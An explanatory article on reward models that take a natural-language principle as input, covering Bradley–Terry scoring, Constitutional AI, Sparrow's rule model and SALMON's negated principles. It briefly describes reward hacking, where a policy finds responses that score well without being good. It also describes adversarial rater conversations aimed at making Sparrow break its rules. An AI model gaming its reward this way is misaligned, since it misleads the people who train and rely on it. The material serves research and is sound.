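# Reward models that take a natural-language principle as an input

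## What it means to give a reward model a principle

A reward model, usually itself a language model, takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers of AI assistants use these scores to train another language model, called the policy, or to pick the best of several answers that the policy has produced. Most reward models learn one standard of quality from examples of which answers people preferred, and changing that standard takes new examples and more training. A principle-conditioned reward model also takes a principle as input, which is a plain-language statement of what a good response should or should not do, such as "be brief". Changing the principle should change the scores. Papers also call these models instructable, principle-following or context-aware.

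### Scores from comparisons

The usual training material is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one. Write x for the prompt, y for a response and r(x, y) for the score. To connect scores with labels, developers borrow a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a labeller picks response A over response B:

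P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the actual labels as probable as possible. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the Bradley–Terry loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

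which is close to zero when the chosen response leads by a wide margin, and large when the order is badly wrong. The standard construction, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it, is a language model with one small extra layer that converts the internal state at the last token into a single number. Only the gap between two scores enters the loss. Add ten points to every response to a prompt and nothing changes, so a score of 1.5 means nothing by itself.

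Next comes reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. The quantity to maximise is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started from, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from the copy's. The number β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty is necessary because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy optimized hard enough against it will find responses that score well without being good, a problem called reward hacking.

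Most of this training uses one of two algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) compares each score with a baseline that a second network, the critic, predicts, and it makes better-than-expected responses more likely in small, clipped steps. The critic is often as large as the policy, and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) treats the memory it needs as the method's bottleneck. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, has no critic. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and uses their mean score as the baseline. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that if every response in the group gets the same score, the prompt contributes nothing to learning apart from the drift penalty.

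### Why one standard is not enough

All of this assumes that one answer to a prompt is simply better than another. Disagreement among human labellers gives some reason to doubt that. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement between annotators as low as about 65% on two-way comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Careless work could produce such a figure, but the paper also quotes an early paper by Ziegler and colleagues, who found consistent labelling difficult even for honest labellers, including themselves.

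Pitis and colleagues take their preferred explanation from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances. Most comparisons of chatbot answers are non-basic because they depend on the circumstances. The better reply to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor, and the better reply to an etiquette question may depend on where they live. A labeller who doesn't know these facts has to guess them, and the label doesn't include the guess.

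Even when annotators were given a standard, the dataset may not include it. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that many public preference datasets do not document their annotation criteria, and that most record the annotators' judgments but not the reasons for them. A reward model trained on such data has to infer the standard from the judgments, and it may learn a shortcut such as rewarding length.

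Even a perfectly documented standard would suit only some uses. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a customer-service chatbot should probably give short answers, while a research assistant should give thorough ones. The conventional remedy is to collect new preference data and retrain the reward model for each use, which can require a lot of data. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of human preference annotations used for Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat at more than 1.4 million.

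### One pair, two principles

Conditioning adds an argument to the function. The score becomes r(x, y, p), where p is the text of the principle, and the Bradley–Terry formula carries over with p held fixed:

P(A over B, given p) = σ(r(x, A, p) − r(x, B, p))

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue. Response A is two sentences long, and response B is four paragraphs on the scattering of light. Given the principle "be brief", the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that a labeller applying this principle prefers A with probability 0.73. Given "explain fully", it scores A at 0.2 and B at 2.2. B leads by 2, so the predicted probability that the labeller prefers B is 0.88.

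A reward model that doesn't take the principle p as an input would need r(x, A) − r(x, B) to equal both 1 and −2, which is impossible. More data or a bigger network won't help, because the model would still lack that input.

Such a model instead learns a compromise. If the labellers applying each principle supply half the labels, A wins about 43% of the comparisons (the average of 0.73 and 0.12). The loss is lowest when σ of the gap equals that share, which puts B ahead by 0.30, a gap that fits neither group of labellers. For many responses and many hidden standards, Pitis and colleagues cite a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that ordinary Bradley–Terry training combines the standards by the Borda rule, an election method that credits each candidate for every rival it beats on every ballot.

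The policy then learns the same compromise. Suppose a toy policy can only answer A or B, starts out giving each half the time, and trains with β = 0.5. The penalised objective then has an exact solution, in which the odds of A against B are e^((score of A − score of B) / β). Training under "be brief" produces a policy that gives A 88% of the time, and training under "explain fully" produces one that gives B 98% of the time. Training with the principle-blind reward model produces one that gives B nearly two-thirds of the time, whether the application needs brief answers or full explanations.

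Formally, the principle p can be treated as part of the prompt, and Pitis and colleagues do treat a prompt plus its context as one extended prompt. It is still useful to distinguish p from the prompt x, because the policy answers x and need not receive p. For example, a developer can reward brevity on prompts that never mention length, and the finished assistant will tend to be brief without being told to.

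Bradley–Terry training fixes only the gaps between scores for responses to the same prompt under the same principle, so scores under different principles can't be compared. In the example, Response B scores 0.5 under one principle and 2.2 under the other, but this doesn't show that B satisfies the second principle better. GRPO is unaffected as long as every response in a group is scored under the same principle, because subtracting the group's mean removes any constant added to all the scores. If a group mixes principles, each principle can add a different arbitrary constant, and subtracting the mean no longer removes them.

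### Where the principle enters

In ordinary preference training the principle, if there is one, sits in the instructions to the labellers. No model receives it.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used written principles to label a reward model's training data. They wrote 16 principles about harmlessness. For each comparison, they showed a language model, called the feedback model, a conversation, two possible responses and one principle drawn at random, and asked it a multiple-choice question about which response was better under that principle. They used the probabilities it assigned to the two options as the label. They collected 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way, mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, and trained an ordinary reward model on the result. That reward model takes only a prompt and a response as input, so the principles affect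 its scores only through the training labels.

This loss mattered little for their purpose, because many of the 16 principles were quite similar and drawing on all of them gave a more robust reward model than using one throughout. Averaging over near-paraphrases plausibly cancels quirks of wording, but averaging over "be brief" and "explain fully" gives the useless 0.30 from the example above.

Changing a principle is awkward in Constitutional AI. Bai and colleagues found that policies trained for too long could become overly harsh or attach stock reassurances ("you are valid, valued, and cared for") to their answers to hostile prompts. Rewording the principles seemed to help. A reworded principle can affect the policy through the reward signal only after the feedback model has produced new labels and the developers have trained a new reward model on them. No human has to relabel anything,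 which saves work compared with ordinary preference training, but the rest of the pipeline has to run again.

When a reward model takes the principle as an input at scoring time, developers can change the principle without retraining the model. Sun and colleagues draw this contrast with Constitutional AI. Their scoring template contains the user's prompt, the assistant's response, the judging principles, and the score, in that order. A developer can edit the principles in the middle of reinforcement learning. The model's architecture doesn't need to change either, because the principle is extra text that comes before the point where the model computes its score, so the score can depend on it.

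A reward model can use the principle it is given, but training doesn't guarantee that it will. If the same answer is better under most of the principles in the training data, a model that ignores the principle will still fit most of the labels. Much of the research is therefore about the training signal. Sun and colleagues trained on principles together with their negations, Pitis and colleagues trained on pairs whose better answer changes with the context, and Yu and colleagues trained a model to reason from the principle before it scores.

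A developer with one settled standard may gain little from conditioning a reward model on a principle, and could reasonably stay with Constitutional AI. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that conditioning shifts part of the work from judging responses to specifying the context, which falls to whoever writes the principle. They also acknowledge that a reward model that faithfully follows the wrong context will still judge responses wrongly.

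### Who writes the principle

In every case so far, a person supplied the principle, but some reward models write their own. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model, which means that it writes text before giving its verdict. It writes principles suited to the query and the responses, critiques the responses against those principles, and scores each response from 1 to 10. The models in *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) first classify the task. For a chat question, the model writes a rubric with weights and a justification, then uses it to compare two responses. For mathematics or code, it solves the problem and checks the responses against its solution.

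These systems look similar to principle-conditioned models because in both, the verdict follows from a principle in the text. They differ in what determines the correct verdict. Chen and colleagues give their judge a reward of +1 when it picks the response that the dataset labels as better and −1 otherwise, and DeepSeek-GRM's training follows the same logic. The rubric can vary from prompt to prompt, but the dataset has already settled which response is better. On the question about the sky, there would be one correct winner, whatever the application. Yu and colleagues object that different rankings of the same two responses can be reasonable under different criteria, and that a judge that writes its own principles does not fully allow for this.

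Self-written principles also vary in quality. In a preliminary test by the DeepSeek researchers, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 76.1 on a hard subset of RewardBench, a collection of labelled preference pairs, and 75.9 when it judged by its own principles. Google's Gemma-2-27B, a weaker judge, improved from 59.1 to 64.0. When the researchers kept only principles that led to correct verdicts, the scores rose to 77.8 and 68.0. A judge in use cannot apply this filter, because it requires knowing the answers, but the gains suggest that the choice of principle matters a good deal. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on RewardBench 2 fell from 57.04% to 50.63% when it followed its own rubrics.

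A judge that writes its own principles has to infer the standard behind the labels, and it can guess badly. This problem doesn't arise when a person supplies the principle, because the supplied text is the standard. We then only need to test whether the score follows it. *AdaPRA* (2026), a system that judges long runs of work by data-science agents, doesn't fit neatly into either category because it receives its rubrics as input and can also revise them.

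### Principle, criterion, rubric, rule

Usage varies from paper to paper. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, offer the tidiest scheme. A principle is a single dimension of quality. A constitution is a general set of them, chosen before anyone has seen a particular prompt. A rubric is a list of criteria c₁ to c_K, often written for one prompt, and each criterion names something to assess, such as correctness or clarity. The reward adds up the results:

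r(x, y) = w₁ · s(c₁, x, y) + … + w_K · s(c_K, x, y)

where s is the score on one criterion and w its weight. The rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) show the scale this can reach. For each question in medicine or science, a language model wrote 7 to 20 self-contained items from a reference answer and marked each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

Yu and colleagues use "principle" more loosely, for any specification in plain language, including several criteria in order of priority. Shan and Shao might well call that a rubric. The looser sense is more convenient for r(x, y, p), where p can be three words or a page, and the model may score each criterion separately or read the whole text and return one number. A rule is the narrowest kind of principle, specific enough that a judge can say yes or no when asked whether a response breaks it.

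## Scoring a response against one rule with a yes-or-no answer

The simplest principle-conditioned reward model is a language model asked whether a response followed a rule. The developer fills a template with the conversation, one rule, and a request to answer "Yes" or "No". A language model generates text by giving every token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of coming next, so the developer can read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" at the first position of the answer without generating any text.

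These two tokens usually take nearly all of the probability. *Using Foundation Models to Detect Policy Violations with Minimal Supervision* (2023) found that they summed to almost 1, and that the probability of "Yes" correlated well with the average rating from human raters. Dividing removes whatever is left over:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has probability 0.72 and "No" has 0.08, the score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), a study of AI agents on long tasks, still uses this formula.

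### Sparrow's 23 rules

DeepMind built an early reward model of this kind for Sparrow, a research chatbot that answers questions and can search Google for evidence. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules for the chatbot in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. Some forbid threats, insults and stereotypes. Others forbid it from claiming to have a body or feelings, or from giving financial advice, though it may answer general questions about investment. A few require it to stay on topic and not repeat itself. The team kept each rule short and standalone because a rater had to understand it without reading the other 22.

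To collect data, the researchers showed a rater one rule and asked for a conversation that would lead the chatbot to break it. The rater then judged whether the chatbot had broken the rule, on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The researchers discarded the "unsure" ratings and grouped the rest into break or follow. The 14,576 conversations collected this way provided most of the training data. The rule against claiming feelings or opinions got 4,302 ratings, but the rule against sexual aggression got only 284, partly because the researchers limited how much offensive material they asked raters to produce and read.

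The template presents the conversation, followed by the question "Did Sparrow follow the rule", the text of the rule, and a cue for the answer. Training fine-tunes Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, to maximize the probability of the rater's verdict, "Yes" or "No". A single model learns all the rules, so what it learns about insults and harassment can help it judge sexual aggression. A separate classifier for sexual aggression would have had only 284 ratings to learn from.

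Putting the rule after the conversation saves a lot of computation. A language model's internal state at each token depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the developer can compute the states for the conversation once and reuse them for every rule. If the rule came first, the model would have to process the conversation again for each rule. For a conversation of 1,000 tokens and 23 rules that each take 30 tokens with their question, checking the rules separately means processing 23 × 1,030 = 23,690 tokens. Reusing the conversation's states reduces this to 1,000 + 23 × 30 = 1,690, about a fourteenth as many. Glaese and colleagues still expected to need further work on the architecture for hundreds or thousands of rules.

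### Combining rules with preferences

A chatbot that refuses every request breaks few rules and helps nobody. Sparrow therefore had a second, principle-blind reward model, which the team trained on raters' choices of the best reply. At answering time, the system writes eight candidate replies, four of them with search results, and shows the user the one with the highest combined score:

R = σ(R_pref − R_avg) × (s₁ · s₂ · … · s_n)^(1/n)

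Here R_pref is the preference score of the reply, R_avg is the average preference score on a validation set, and s_i is the probability that the reply follows rule i. The first factor is the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater would prefer this reply to an average one. The second is the geometric mean of the s_i.

With a geometric mean, a response can win despite clearly breaking a rule. Suppose a response scores 0.98 on 22 rules and 0.05 on the last, indicating an almost certain violation. Its mean is 0.86, against 0.98 for a response that scores 0.98 on every rule. If the response that breaks the rule is one point above average in preference, its total is 0.73 × 0.86 = 0.63. A compliant response of average preference gets 0.50 × 0.98 = 0.49 and loses. For the compliant response to win, the other response's score on the broken rule would have to fall below about 0.00016. Each rule counts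 for less as more rules are added. A veto avoids this problem. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which describes a system for training models that answer questions about images, one confirmed serious fault cancels the credit a response has earned elsewhere.

Glaese and colleagues also used both reward models in reinforcement learning. They put the two kinds of score on a common scale and added the preference score to the mean of the rule scores. They then subtracted a small penalty for length and a large one for bad formatting.

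Raters who tried to make the finished Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. According to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), the original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often. Raters also preferred Sparrow's replies more often than the baselines'.

These results combine the effects of the rule model, the preference model, search and hostile training conversations. To separate some of these effects, Glaese and colleagues trained variants without search or reranking. When the reward was the preference model's score alone, raters liked the replies much more than the original model's, but the policy broke more rules. Adding the rule model's score to the reward reduced violations, and so did adding hostile conversations to the training. The variant with both broke the fewest rules, and raters still preferred it to the original by a substantial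 margin.

Sparrow was no more resistant than the baselines on the rules about stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. The team suspected a shortage of data, along with persuasive search results and preference raters who had never seen the rules. A shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, because the rule on medical advice had 1,168 ratings. That was more than the rule on staying on topic or the rule against threats, which had only 517, and neither of those is among the five.

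### Specific rules against a general one

Glaese and colleagues used 1,078 new conversations to test whether it was worth writing 23 rules, when one rule against harmful statements might have covered most of them. In about half of the conversations, raters tried to provoke a violation of a specific rule. In the rest, they tried to provoke harm in general, with the specific rules listed as examples. Raters assigned a specific rule were more likely to provoke a violation of it, especially for rules that don't come readily to mind, such as the one on financial advice.

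People also agreed more about specific rules than about harm in general. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree at chance level and 1 when they always agree, was 0.53 for whether a conversation broke any specific rule and 0.37 for whether it was harmful. The general rule was useful for finding gaps, since at least 19 of 566 conversations aimed at it contained a harm that no specific rule covered.

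The team then trained two classifiers on the same set of fewer than 400 conversations. One was a general safety classifier that learned only whether a conversation broke any rule. The other took a rule as input and predicted whether the conversation broke it, and the team used its highest violation probability across the rules as the overall score. They evaluated both classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random violating conversation above a random clean one.

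| Training data | Rule-conditioned model | General classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half | 0.81 | 0.69 |

With half the data, the rule-conditioned model beat the general classifier trained on all of it. This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of including the rule in the input. The rule-conditioned model was also trained on more detailed labels, which identified the broken rule. Its answers were words that Chinchilla could already produce, while the general classifier needed a new output layer, which is a handicap with so few examples. Every rule in the test had also appeared in training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would work with a new one.

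### NVIDIA's log-odds score

Later systems used the same kind of check with different sets of rules. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), from OpenAI, breaks safety behaviour into small rules (for example, a refusal should not be judgmental) and uses a language model's grades directly as reward. In *RLBFF* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on about 33,000 examples with 1,414 principles. They extracted these principles from written human feedback instead of using a fixed list. More than half are single words, such as "clarity".

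The model sees the conversation, then the principle, and has to answer only "Yes" or "No". Its score is

r = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

with natural logarithms. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give log 9 = 2.20. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give log 1.5 = 0.41, and an even split gives 0. Leftover probability on other tokens makes no difference, because only the ratio of the two counts.

Applying σ to this score gives the normalised probability from the first formula. The two scores therefore rank responses to a prompt in the same order, and a developer who only wants to pick the best of eight replies on one principle can use either.

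The choice between probability and log-odds does matter in GRPO, because the algorithm uses the distances between scores. Take three responses with "Yes" probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. If the reward is the probability, the mean is 0.947, so the middle response is just above average and training makes it slightly more likely. If the reward is the log-odds, the scores are 2.20, 2.94 and 4.60, with a mean of 3.25. The middle response is then below average, and training reinforces only the best one. When all the responses are poor, using log-odds mostly makes the worst one less likely.

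Wang and colleagues think this may help the policy, and they simulated how much weight GRPO would give to different responses. A response with a probability above 0.99 had 3.34 times the average influence with log-odds rewards, 1.86 times with plain probabilities, and 1.01 times with random pass/fail rewards drawn at that probability. GRPO also learns nothing from a group of responses with identical scores, which is common with pass/fail rewards but almost never happens with log-odds.

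Log-odds stretch the differences between near-certain probabilities, which carries a risk that the simulation doesn't address. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 are 2.31 apart in log-odds, more than the distance between 0.5 and 0.9. Because the labels were only yes or no, a difference between two near-certain probabilities could easily come from a quirk of the reward model, and the policy would be trained on it.

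Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, a yes-or-no score has a natural zero, the point where the reward model assigns equal probability to "yes" and "no".

NVIDIA's model is a scalar reward model, meaning it produces its score in one step without writing any reasoning. Each task takes as much computation as generating one token and less than 0.1 second, while the generative reward models in the same comparison took more than 10 seconds. A training step with 128 prompts and four responses to each needs 512 scores. Computing them one after another would take less than a minute with the scalar model and at least 85 minutes with a generative one. Developers run such work in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

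Training also took only 24 hours on a machine with eight H100 chips, compared with 512 hours for NVIDIA's generative version. The generative version's extra reasoning raised the score from 83.6 to 86.2 on RM-Bench and from 76.3 to 81.4 on JudgeBench, two tests that mostly measure whether a reward model recognises correct answers. A long chain of reasoning would probably add little for style rules like "be brief".

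### Why one response, and why only two grades

Wang and colleagues labelled single responses for practical reasons. People reviewing a restaurant seldom compare it point by point with another. Judging one response at a time also avoids position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in a pair. When Wang and colleagues tested RewardAnything, the model from Yu and colleagues, on JudgeBench, it scored 77.1 with the better response first and 65.1 with the better response second.

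Single labels also hold more information than a preference label, which doesn't show which criteria the winning response met. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that anyone who knows which criteria each response meets can work out which response wins under the rubric.

Answers are limited to yes or no because people use longer scales differently. One rater may give a 3 out of 5 where another gives a 4, and Wang and colleagues expect this to get worse when the question is narrow. Most people can say whether a reply is concise, but few could agree on where "concise" ends and "very concise" begins.

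### Partly met rules and matters of degree

P(Yes) measures how confident the model is that a response passes, not how close the response comes to passing. Suppose the rule is "answer every question" and the user asks three. A good judge should be sure that the answer is "No" for a reply that answers two of them, and just as sure for a reply that answers none. The policy then gets almost no extra reward for answering two questions instead of none.

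"Be brief" has a different problem, since no particular length separates brief from long. The probability can work quite well as a measure of degree here. If labellers disagree about how long a brief reply can be, a reward model trained on their verdicts should give gradually lower probabilities as replies get longer. But the model needs borderline cases to learn this, and both teams discarded many of them. Glaese and colleagues dropped the "unsure" ratings and merged "probably" with "definitely". Wang and colleagues removed the 13.8% of extracted principles that were marked as partly met, because "partly" might mean 10% or 90%. They took the low share as a sign that two grades suit most principles.

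Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, shows that pass/fail verdicts hide how far a response's score is from the pass mark. If a judge has a hidden score for each response and a pass mark of 5, scores of 4 and 6 produce a fail and a pass, and so do scores of 1 and 9. Collecting more verdicts will not distinguish the two pairs. A third grade adds a second mark, say at 8, so that the 6 and the 9 get different grades. Cole distorted a judge's scores on mathematics and science answers in 14 ways, all of which were detectable with three grades but not with pass/fail verdicts. Cole recommends rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, although the statistical model behind the analysis failed on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

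*ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, by contrast favors two grades over three. Language-model judges agreed with human graders at a macro F1 (an accuracy measure that counts every grade equally) of 0.72 to 0.76 with two grades, but only 0.53 to 0.57 with three. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad. That conclusion seems too strong, because random guessing would score about 0.5 with two equally common grades and 0.33 with three, so much of the gap could come from the number of grades. Agreement with humans also doesn't show which reward trains the better policy. Still, adding more grades isn't enough by itself. *Autorubric* (2026) warns that a language model asked for a score from 1 to 5 may give 3 to nearly everything, and recommends describing each level.

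Often the better remedy is to split the rule. "Explain fully" could become three checks on an answer about the blue sky: whether it mentions scattering, whether it says that blue light scatters more than red, and whether it explains why the sky isn't violet. *V-Rubrics* adds up weighted yes-or-no checks like these, so a response that passes two of three equally weighted checks gets two-thirds of the credit. The list of checks can grow long. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) counts 48,562 yes-or-no criteria in HealthBench, all written by physicians. Splitting suits rules with parts, like "answer every question". It suits "be brief" less well, because the rule's writer would have to choose cut-offs, such as 50 and 100 words, and shortening a 49-word reply would not raise its score.

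A rule may not apply to the response, as when a rule about medical advice is used to score a recipe, but the template still allows only "Yes" or "No". *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) found that the probabilities from Llama3-70B-Instruct could fluctuate in such cases. It added "Irrelevant" as a third answer and used P(Yes) − P(No) as the score. When the rule doesn't apply, most of the probability goes to "Irrelevant" and the score stays close to zero.

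Some faults show only across many responses. Sparrow's rule against stereotypes can catch an insulting remark about women in science, but not a tendency to leave women out when people ask about notable scientists. Glaese and colleagues measured how far Sparrow's answers leaned towards stereotypes, on a scale from 0 (no lean) to 1 (always stereotyped). On Winogender, a test of whether a model assumes that certain jobs belong to men or women, reinforcement learning raised the figure from 0.06 to 0.10.

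## A reward model trained on principles and their negations

DeepMind trained Sparrow's reward model on human judgments, which it had to collect separately for each rule. For SALMON, Sun and colleagues used a language model to produce the judgments. The resulting reward model takes several principles at once as input and outputs a single score. Its training data includes negated principles, so a model that ignores the principles will get many of the labels wrong.

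### Margins under each principle

The process begins with a policy that has had no reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues prompted a base model with 17 written rules and six worked examples, and fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-2-70b on the resulting answers. This policy writes two responses to each prompt and then acts as the judge of its own work. It sees the prompt, the responses marked (A) and (B), and one principle, and has to choose the better response. The margin is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers:

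m = log P(A) − log P(B)

This is the same calculation as NVIDIA's log-odds score, with "A" and "B" in place of "Yes" and "No". A positive margin favours response A.

To reduce position bias, the judge compares each pair twice, swapping the order of the responses, and averages the two margins. Suppose a response leads by 1.4 when it comes first and by 0.2 when it comes second (invented numbers), for an average of 0.8. If m is the margin without position bias, and coming first adds a constant b while coming second subtracts it, the two results are m + b and m − b, so b (here 0.6) cancels in the average. If the bias is stronger in one order than in the other, half the difference between the two biases remains.

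Constitutional AI drew one principle at random for each comparison, whereas Sun and colleagues computed a margin for every pair under each of ten principles: Concise, Honest and Accurate, Ethical, Natural and Fluent, Specific, Educational and Engaging, Methodical, Multilingual, Creative, and Comprehensive. With 9,800 prompts and each pair judged in both orders, this required about 196,000 judgements. Each judgement only requires reading two probabilities, so the judge writes no text.

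### Opposites and the label

Sun and colleagues also wrote an opposite for each principle. To build a training example, they drew a random subset of the ten principles, replaced some of them with their opposites, and attached the resulting list to the pair of responses. The principle with the largest margin in either direction then sets the label by itself. If s is +1 for a principle in its original form and −1 for its opposite, the rule is:

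p* = the principle in the subset with the largest |m|

label = A if s(p*) · m(p*) > 0, otherwise B

This example reuses the question about the blue sky, where Response A is two sentences long and Response B is four paragraphs long. The margins below are made up.

| Principle | Original form | Comprehensive negated |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Comprehensive | −2.0 | +2.0 |
| Natural and Fluent | +0.3 | +0.3 |
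| Better response | B | A |

Comprehensive has the largest margin by absolute value in both columns, and negating it flips the label from B to A. Negating Concise instead would leave the label at B, because −2.0 would still be the largest margin. Negation changes a margin's sign but not its size, so it can flip the label only when the negated principle has the largest margin.

An appendix to the SALMON paper works through a similar case. Response A scores 2, 3 and 6 on Concise, Ethical and Specific, and Response B scores 1, 5 and 5. The differences are +1, −2 and +1. Ethical determines the label because its difference is the largest in absolute value, and in its original form it would favour B. Sun and colleagues negated it, which changes −2 to +2 and makes A the preferred response. This trains the reward model to score the less ethical response higher when it is given the negated principle.

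In this example, the judge never receives the negated principle. The procedure reverses the sign of the original margin, which is correct only if the two principles are true opposites. The negation of Concise is not a true opposite because it describes evasiveness ("circumvent directly addressing the task or providing an answer"). A long, direct answer is neither concise nor evasive, but reversing the margin would label it more evasive than a more concise answer, so some labels for negated principles must be wrong.

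### Why negation makes the text matter

When one response is better written and better informed than the other, most of the ten principles will probably favour it, so a reward model that has learned to judge general quality can ignore the principles.

Suppose each principle has an even chance of being negated. Then, whichever principle decides the label for a given pair, the preferred response is A half the time and B half the time. A model that ignores the principles does best by giving both responses the same score, for an average Bradley–Terry loss of log 2, or about 0.69. A model that uses the principles can bring the loss much closer to zero, so training favors using them.

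Training pushes the model less strongly to use the principles when negation is rarer. If each principle has a one-in-four chance of being negated, a model that ignores the principles but has learned general quality is right on 75% of the pairs where all the principles agree, and its loss on those pairs can fall to 0.56. Sun and colleagues say only that they negated principles at random, so we can't calculate how strong the push was.

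The wording of the opposites also makes it harder for the reward model to rely on keywords. The original Ethical principle is that content should be free from offensive, discriminatory or harmful material. Its opposite is that the AI should "avoid producing content that is free from" the same things. A model that favours the safer response whenever the principle contains the word "harmful" will get the second version wrong, because it fails to take account of "avoid".

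A model could still take a shortcut by learning to score general quality, detecting whether the principle favors something good or bad, and reversing the score if it favors something bad. This would require learning very little about what each principle means. Mixing original and negated principles in one list makes the shortcut harder, because the model then has to identify which principle separates the two responses most.

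A negated principle reverses the usual preference between responses, but a principle can be worded negatively without doing so. For example, "avoidance of repetition", which Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA extracted from human feedback, still describes a good response. Pitis and colleagues tested models with a criterion that should reverse their normal judgements, but for training they preferred pairs in which each response is better in some realistic context. SALMON's negated principles are easier to make than such pairs, but few developers will ever want an evasive or offensive assistant.

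### What is lost when one principle decides

Taking the label from the principle with the largest margin plausibly reduces noise, because the judge is most confident there. A randomly chosen principle would often have a margin close to zero, making the label little better than chance.

But the rule discards the results for the other principles. Margins of +2.0, −1.9 and −1.9 produce the label A, although B is better under two of the three principles and by nearly as much. Adding the margins would give −1.8 and the label B. The rule also conflicts with the reward model's input template, where the list of principles ends with a statement that a good response should meet all of them.

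A judge's confidence is also a poor measure of a principle's importance. A reply in the wrong language is easier to spot than a subtle factual error, so Multilingual will tend to outweigh Honest and Accurate when both could matter. If each subset contains three of the ten principles, the two with the smallest margins on a pair can never determine its label.

The rule can even produce preferences that no reward model of this kind could fit. Take three responses to one prompt, with invented scores on three principles:

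| Response | Principle 1 | Principle 2 | Principle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 3 |

X beats Y because its 3-point lead on Principle 1 is the largest difference between them. For the same reason, Y beats Z on Principle 2 and Z beats X on Principle 3. A scalar reward model gives each response one number under a given list of principles, so it can't represent this cycle. SALMON's training data has only two responses per prompt, so no single prompt contains a cycle, but the reward model still has to generalize from labels that follow a rule it can't reproduce exactly.

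### From labels to a score

The reward model is a LLaMA model with the usual extra layer that turns the internal state at the last token into a score. The template in the appendix contains the response, the user's prompt and the sampled principles, in that order, and ends with the words "The quality of the output is". The model scores the response on all the sampled principles in one pass, whereas Sparrow's model needed a separate query for each rule. Because the principles share a single score, the developer can't tell which one raised or lowered it.

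The 9,800 prompts are the opening messages of conversations in OpenAssistant, a public collection. Each pair of responses can be used many times. If subsets contain three principles, there are 120 ways to choose the principles and eight ways to choose which of them to negate, so one pair could appear with 960 different lists.

Sun and colleagues first trained the reward model on 160,000 human comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and another 160,000 from SHP, a Stanford dataset. These comparisons had no principles attached, and they outnumbered the distinct pairs with principles by about 33 to 1. This preliminary training was meant to help the model generalize and to make reward hacking harder.

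Sun and colleagues say their assistant, Dromedary-2, used zero human preference annotations. They collected none of their own, but their reward model learned from 160,000 human judgements that Anthropic had already paid for, which complicates the paper's main selling point.

### Changing the principles

Sun and colleagues tested the reward model directly on Anthropic's pairs, counting how often it gave the better response the higher score. Random guessing would score 50%. The plain model in the table is the principle-blind control, which had only the preliminary training. The last two rows give results for the labelling model, the policy that produced the margins, when asked which response was more helpful or more harmless.

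| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Self-praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 71.8 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
| Helpful principles | 72.1 | 64.1 | 17.3 |
| Safety principles | 59.2 | 71.2 | 15.0 |
| Principle against self-comment | 69.8 | 66.9 | 89.8 |
| Labelling model, asked about helpfulness | 68.4 | 44.2 | 20.0 |
| Labelling model, asked about harmlessness | 67.2 | 54.3 | 19.1 |

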